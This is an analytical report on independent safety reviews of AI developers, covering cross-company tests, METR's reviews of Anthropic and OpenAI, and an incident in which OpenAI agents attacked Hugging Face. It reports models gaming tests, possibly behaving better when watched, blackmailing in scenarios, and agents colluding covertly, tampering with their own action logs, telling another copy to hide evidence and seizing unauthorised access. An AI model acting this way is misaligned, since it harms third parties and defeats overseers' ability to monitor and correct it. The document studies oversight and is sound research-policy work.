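METR's reviewers also have many chances to get to know the companies they review. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, safeguards or risk reports, and three pieces of similar work for OpenAI. In two of these, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

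Most of these ties are public because the evaluators disclosed them. METR therefore looks more closely connected than an organisation that doesn't disclose its employees' friendships, and choosing evaluators with the fewest known ties would favour those that disclose less.

### Reasons to expect candour

Despite their close ties, people in this small field do not act as a united group in public. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and Reuters reports that both are seeking trillion-dollar valuations as they prepare to sell shares to the public. A safety researcher from one would have a commercial reason to find fault with the other, much as audit firms reviewed their competitors more harshly. METR doesn't sell competing products, so competition gives it less reason to be candid.

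Safety researchers also criticise developers openly. After OpenAI announced its four assessors, many AI researchers said the assessors did not appear to have the access the company had promised, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In their open letter, the evaluators demanded full editorial control over their findings while some of them were negotiating with developers. Organisations that cared only about being invited back would probably have kept quiet.

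Some researchers have left AI companies and raised concerns about safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. He then joined Anthropic. CNBC reports that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development after researchers had left his company and warned that the technology threatened human existence. If people like these became reviewers, they might be harder on their former employers than a stranger would be, so an outsider can infer little from a job move about which way a reviewer leans.

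This is good evidence that many people in the field will speak out even when it hurts them personally, but weaker evidence about how they review. Public critics mostly object to a company's policies, which everyone can see, while a review finding may concern a fault that perhaps six people know about. A reviewer who signs an angry open letter might still let a colleague at the company soften the wording of such a finding.

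### Reviewers from other countries

Foreign reviewers might already know the American evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute works with METR and helps fund it. METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and Epoch has consulted for both the British government and the European office. British and European officials therefore share advisers, and sometimes former colleagues, with the American evaluators.

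A Chinese reviewer would probably have fewer friends at OpenAI and no chance of a grant from the same donors. But they might have similar ties to Chinese developers, and China's rivalry with the United States could affect what they criticised, as rivalry does when hostile governments review each other's human rights records.

Technical assumptions spread between countries more easily than friendships do. METR helped to develop the idea that a company should measure its models' capabilities and strengthen its safeguards as those capabilities grow. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, and METR's list of companies with safety policies includes G42, from the United Arab Emirates. METR now reviews some of these companies and also advises European officials on methods.

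The idea may well be sound. But if the tests underestimate a model, perhaps because it performs worse when it detects that it is being tested, the company may choose safeguards that are too weak. An evaluator using similar tests could then approve those safeguards, and so could a regulator who learned the method from that evaluator. Even a reviewer in Beijing who had never met anyone at OpenAI could make the same mistake if he had learned to test models from the same papers.

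## What reviewers of AI developers have published, and on what terms

Readers should find it easier to look for softened findings in AI safety reviews than in nuclear ones, because AI reviewers publish reports and often describe what the developer let them see and change. But they rarely publish their drafts, so it is easier to tell whether a developer had the opportunity to weaken a criticism than whether it did.

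### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results. Each company used the other's models through the public interface for outside programmers, and both relaxed some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The reviewers could see how a finished model behaved but, unlike reviewers who visit a nuclear plant, could not watch how the other company worked.

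*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. In the largest test, a version of Claude acted as the user in thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often complied with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it, and gave advice on planning terrorist attacks. A simple request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most tests.

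OpenAI (2025) found that two Claude models were good at following their original instructions when a user tried to override them. The models were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer.

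Both companies published real criticism of a competitor, but it did the competitor little harm. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could reply that the new model was much better in several of the areas Anthropic had criticised. Anthropic similarly pointed to progress in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company had to delay or withdraw a product because of what its rival found.

The companies also exchanged results before publication, to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. Neither described a right to approve the other's report. The exchange gave each company a chance to correct mistakes, but it also showed each what its rival was about to publish while there was still time to change its own report. To prevent this, Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had finished. Outsiders can't tell whether either company held anything back without seeing the earlier drafts.

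Anthropic's summary is more favorable than the full report on one point. It describes both o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. Later in the report, Bowman and colleagues group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. The difference may reflect the weight given to other tests. In one set of fictional scenarios, for example, o4-mini resorted to blackmail in 1 percent of runs, compared with 9 percent for o3. This is weak evidence of softening because the harsher judgment appears in the same document, but anyone who read only the summary would have missed that judgment.

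Anthropic also reported unfavorable results for its own models. It found that Claude Opus 4 was the most likely to leak information about apparent wrongdoing without permission, and that the Claude models had succeeded more often than OpenAI's at hidden sabotage. It attributed most of the second difference to its test software, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. This was fair to OpenAI, and it does not fit the pattern among audit firms, which were harsher on competitors. Both companies declined to give a precise ranking of the models because each knew its own models better and had more access to them, which was a good technical reason but also spared both of them an embarrassing comparison.

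Testing a rival's model can expose a blind spot, and OpenAI welcomed some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios. But Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around faults it already knew in Claude, and some of OpenAI's conversations used tricks that people had discovered while attacking OpenAI's models. Each company was therefore best equipped to find faults in the other's models that resembled those in its own. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities.

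OpenAI thought common testing tools would make further rounds easier. Anthropic expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety work, because they took a lot of organising and required skill with unfamiliar models. It preferred to release its test materials for anyone to use. Outsiders can then repeat a test on a public model without asking the developer's permission, which no confidential review allows.

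### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released two reviews alongside it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

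METR had much better access than OpenAI had a few months earlier. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, the internal review, samples of test data and written answers to questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

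One of these assumptions turned out to be doubtful. Reviewers can learn about a model's intentions from its written reasoning only if training has not taught the model to leave suspicious thoughts out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer could have repeated the mistake in good faith by accepting the first answer.

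METR agreed that the risk was low, but it raised three significant objections:

- The model might pursue bad aims without ever writing about them.
- It might recognise tests and behave better during them, to a greater extent than Anthropic allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models.

METR did not think these objections changed the conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

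An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the published version. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections by changing its report, and METR had added some new ones. This process worked well for improving the report but was less useful as assurance, because readers could not tell which objections METR had dropped because Anthropic fixed a problem and which because Anthropic persuaded METR to drop them.

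METR later addressed this by publishing both an earlier and a later review, so readers can see whether a criticism became milder between them. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's claims about AI systems that automate research, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers still cannot tell whether the reviewer dropped a criticism before finishing the first review.

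Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could examine the 2025 review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR compared the redacted and complete versions of Anthropic's report and told readers that the deletions were small, properly marked and justified. It persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the hidden evidence in general terms. METR (2026) recorded that, for the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic showed it five passages removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

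METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer model. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs would match. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. A nuclear review team would be very unlikely to rely on one interview, but METR deserves credit for disclosing the number.

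### A review that needed OpenAI's approval

In June 2026 METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more restrictive terms. METR (2026) said at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the team's review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat its work as robust oversight.

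OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR mainly wanted to measure how long a task the model could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. This was difficult because the model exploited faults in the tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

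| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, so its judgment about the threshold was not fully independent of the developer.

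METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, since a company that catches cheating might also catch something worse. A critic could call this a generous way to present bad news, but METR made it fairly clear that the reassurance covered only faults that are easy to see. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI had shared already included a model telling another copy to conceal evidence. METR wrote that no ordinary test before release could settle the matter, because a reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

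### What METR chose to leave out

METR had more freedom in its Frontier Risk Report, published a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol post. The report examined how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. Each company could remove private information about itself, but none could veto the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

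In return, METR let companies withdraw, without the public being told, at any point before they had approved the release of private information. INPO's members could not leave so easily. METR's terms may have persuaded a nervous company to take part, but the participants may not be a representative sample, since a company that disliked METR's early findings could have withdrawn.

METR also disclosed that it had avoided inviting comparisons between companies, objected to deletions only when it thought them fairly important, and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. It linked these choices to its need for good working relationships. This is unusually direct evidence about how a reviewer's dependence on access affects what it publishes. INPO's bluntest comments on Peach Bottom, by contrast, reached outsiders only because the plant's owner passed them on.

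It is less clear that METR softened any findings. It said the claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and any careful editor would drop such claims. But METR made those judgments while hoping to be invited back, and a reviewer without that hope might have applied a different standard. The decision not to compare companies is a clearer loss for the public. A customer or regulator might want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. Comparison also mattered at INPO's annual meeting, where executives took their grades seriously because they could see everyone else's.

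### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the agents had also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI invited two METR employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

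METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported uncomfortable findings for OpenAI. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Some had tampered with the records of their own actions. METR also kept asking for better evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used their main message board.

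Even so, METR had less access than it thinks such an investigation needs. The Decoder summarised METR's general recommendations, which readers can compare with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR says investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and also closed to its own researchers |
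| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None; how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed questions |

The agreed scope probably mattered more than these gaps. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides settled on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was sensible because some of the tasks were impossible, but its answer might shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

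The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's plans to prevent another. They also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Platformer noted that, by OpenAI's account, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. METR could report honestly on everything it was asked about without addressing these matters. Deloitte was in a similar position when it reviewed Andersen without examining the Enron audits, except that METR listed the main exclusions prominently in its report.

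OpenAI could delete any private information from the text, although it had agreed beforehand that METR could describe the general terms of the investigation. METR stated that, apart from deletions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the rest. Comparing the two versions could reveal a good deal about whether reviewers are blunter in private.

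METR also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after hearing from OpenAI. It had reported no changes of tone after developers checked its 2025 review or its June post. The changes may have made the report fairer or easier to read, and METR stood by its substantive claims. But METR also said it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. Sceptics of peer review predict this kind of pressure. Without the earlier draft, readers cannot judge whether the pressure made any finding milder than the evidence warranted.

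The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents because the transcripts were so long. They considered these agents less reliable than human researchers and hard to check. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied free as part of about $400,000 in computing credits. That model had also taken part in the incident, on a smaller scale. The risk of a shared blind spot is presumably high when reviewers use the same model as some of the agents under investigation. METR did not say whether it had repeated the work with another company's model.

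### Why published criticism is weak evidence of candour

All these reports contain criticism, but that does not show that the reviewers published all their findings. A reviewer who withheld the worst finding would still have good reason to publish some lesser ones, because a report without any criticism would look suspicious.

An invented example shows how little a reader can infer. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a review has left out something important. Reviewers who leave something out still publish some criticism 80 percent of the time, and those who leave nothing out do so 90 percent of the time. After reading a critical review, the reader should put the chance of an important omission at

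(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 28%.

The criticism has barely changed the reader's estimate. A finding that the developer would have badly wanted to suppress is more informative. If 60 percent of the reviewers who leave nothing out publish such a finding, but only 10 percent of the others do, the chance that the review omits something important falls to about 7 percent. The amount of trouble that the reported faults would cause the developer is therefore more informative than the number of faults. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack does better by this standard than Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI was already replacing.

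A developer's decision not to change a review is also weak evidence that the reviewer wrote freely. Anthropic changed nothing in METR's 2025 review, but METR knew while writing that Anthropic would read it first. A reviewer in that position may leave out anything the developer might veto.

METR's statements about redactions are more useful, because METR would have to lie outright to hide an important deletion by a developer. But METR decides what counts as important, and it acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that this judgment was subjective. The statements also cover only what companies removed, not claims that METR chose not to write down.

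Most of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of METR's reviews comes from METR itself, and those weaknesses don't mean that it is hiding anything serious. It explained in a footnote how the developer could have blocked its conclusions, which an organisation that wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to do. But this openness concerns the terms of the review, and a reviewer can disclose those fully and still hesitate over a finding that would embarrass the developer that gave it access.

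### What newer arrangements would change

The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in 2026 should be able to check more than METR could from outside, much as the engineers stationed at Peach Bottom saw more than INPO's visiting teams. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at a company's monitoring system directly instead of relying on written answers about it.

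Better access does not make evaluators freer to speak, because developers still choose them and pay some of them. Under the terms of the Frontier Risk Report, companies may remove their secrets but cannot veto the conclusions, which is a workable version of the editorial control that evaluators have demanded. The agreement for the June post would be a poor model for embedded evaluators. It let the company block conclusions based on private information, and almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is private, so the company could block nearly the whole report.

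Re-checking the work would also be hard, because a second team would need the same access to the company's secrets. If the company ignores a serious fault and its lawyers object to publication, the evaluator who found it also needs somewhere else to report it, just as the engineers at Peach Bottom could go to the NRC.

Anthropic has proposed that the law require outside review of AI developers. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and documents on their models' abilities and risks. Anthropic would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports and of the developer's tests. The Decoder reported that, under the plan, developers would issue a risk report at least every six months and the evaluator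 could have no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

This would address several weaknesses of the voluntary reviews. A developer could no longer withdraw silently, and an evaluator with a legal duty to publish would have less reason to fear that a blunt report would rule it out of future reviews. Assigning evaluators resembles one part of the Gujarat reform.

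The plan is less clear about how evaluators would be paid. Developers would hire evaluators who have no financial ties to them, but a fee is itself a financial tie unless it comes through someone else. Anthropic wants governments and industry to make sure that evaluators have enough funding, which could lead to a common fund like Gujarat's or to more direct contracts like Anthropic's with Accenture. A rating system could also give evaluators a new reason to please developers, if developers' opinions counted towards the ratings. Ratings based on accuracy would be better, but someone would have to repeat a sample of the evaluators' work. Repeating a test on a public model is fairly easy, but it is much harder to repeat a judgment about whether a company's staff would notice an AI agent hiding what it had done.
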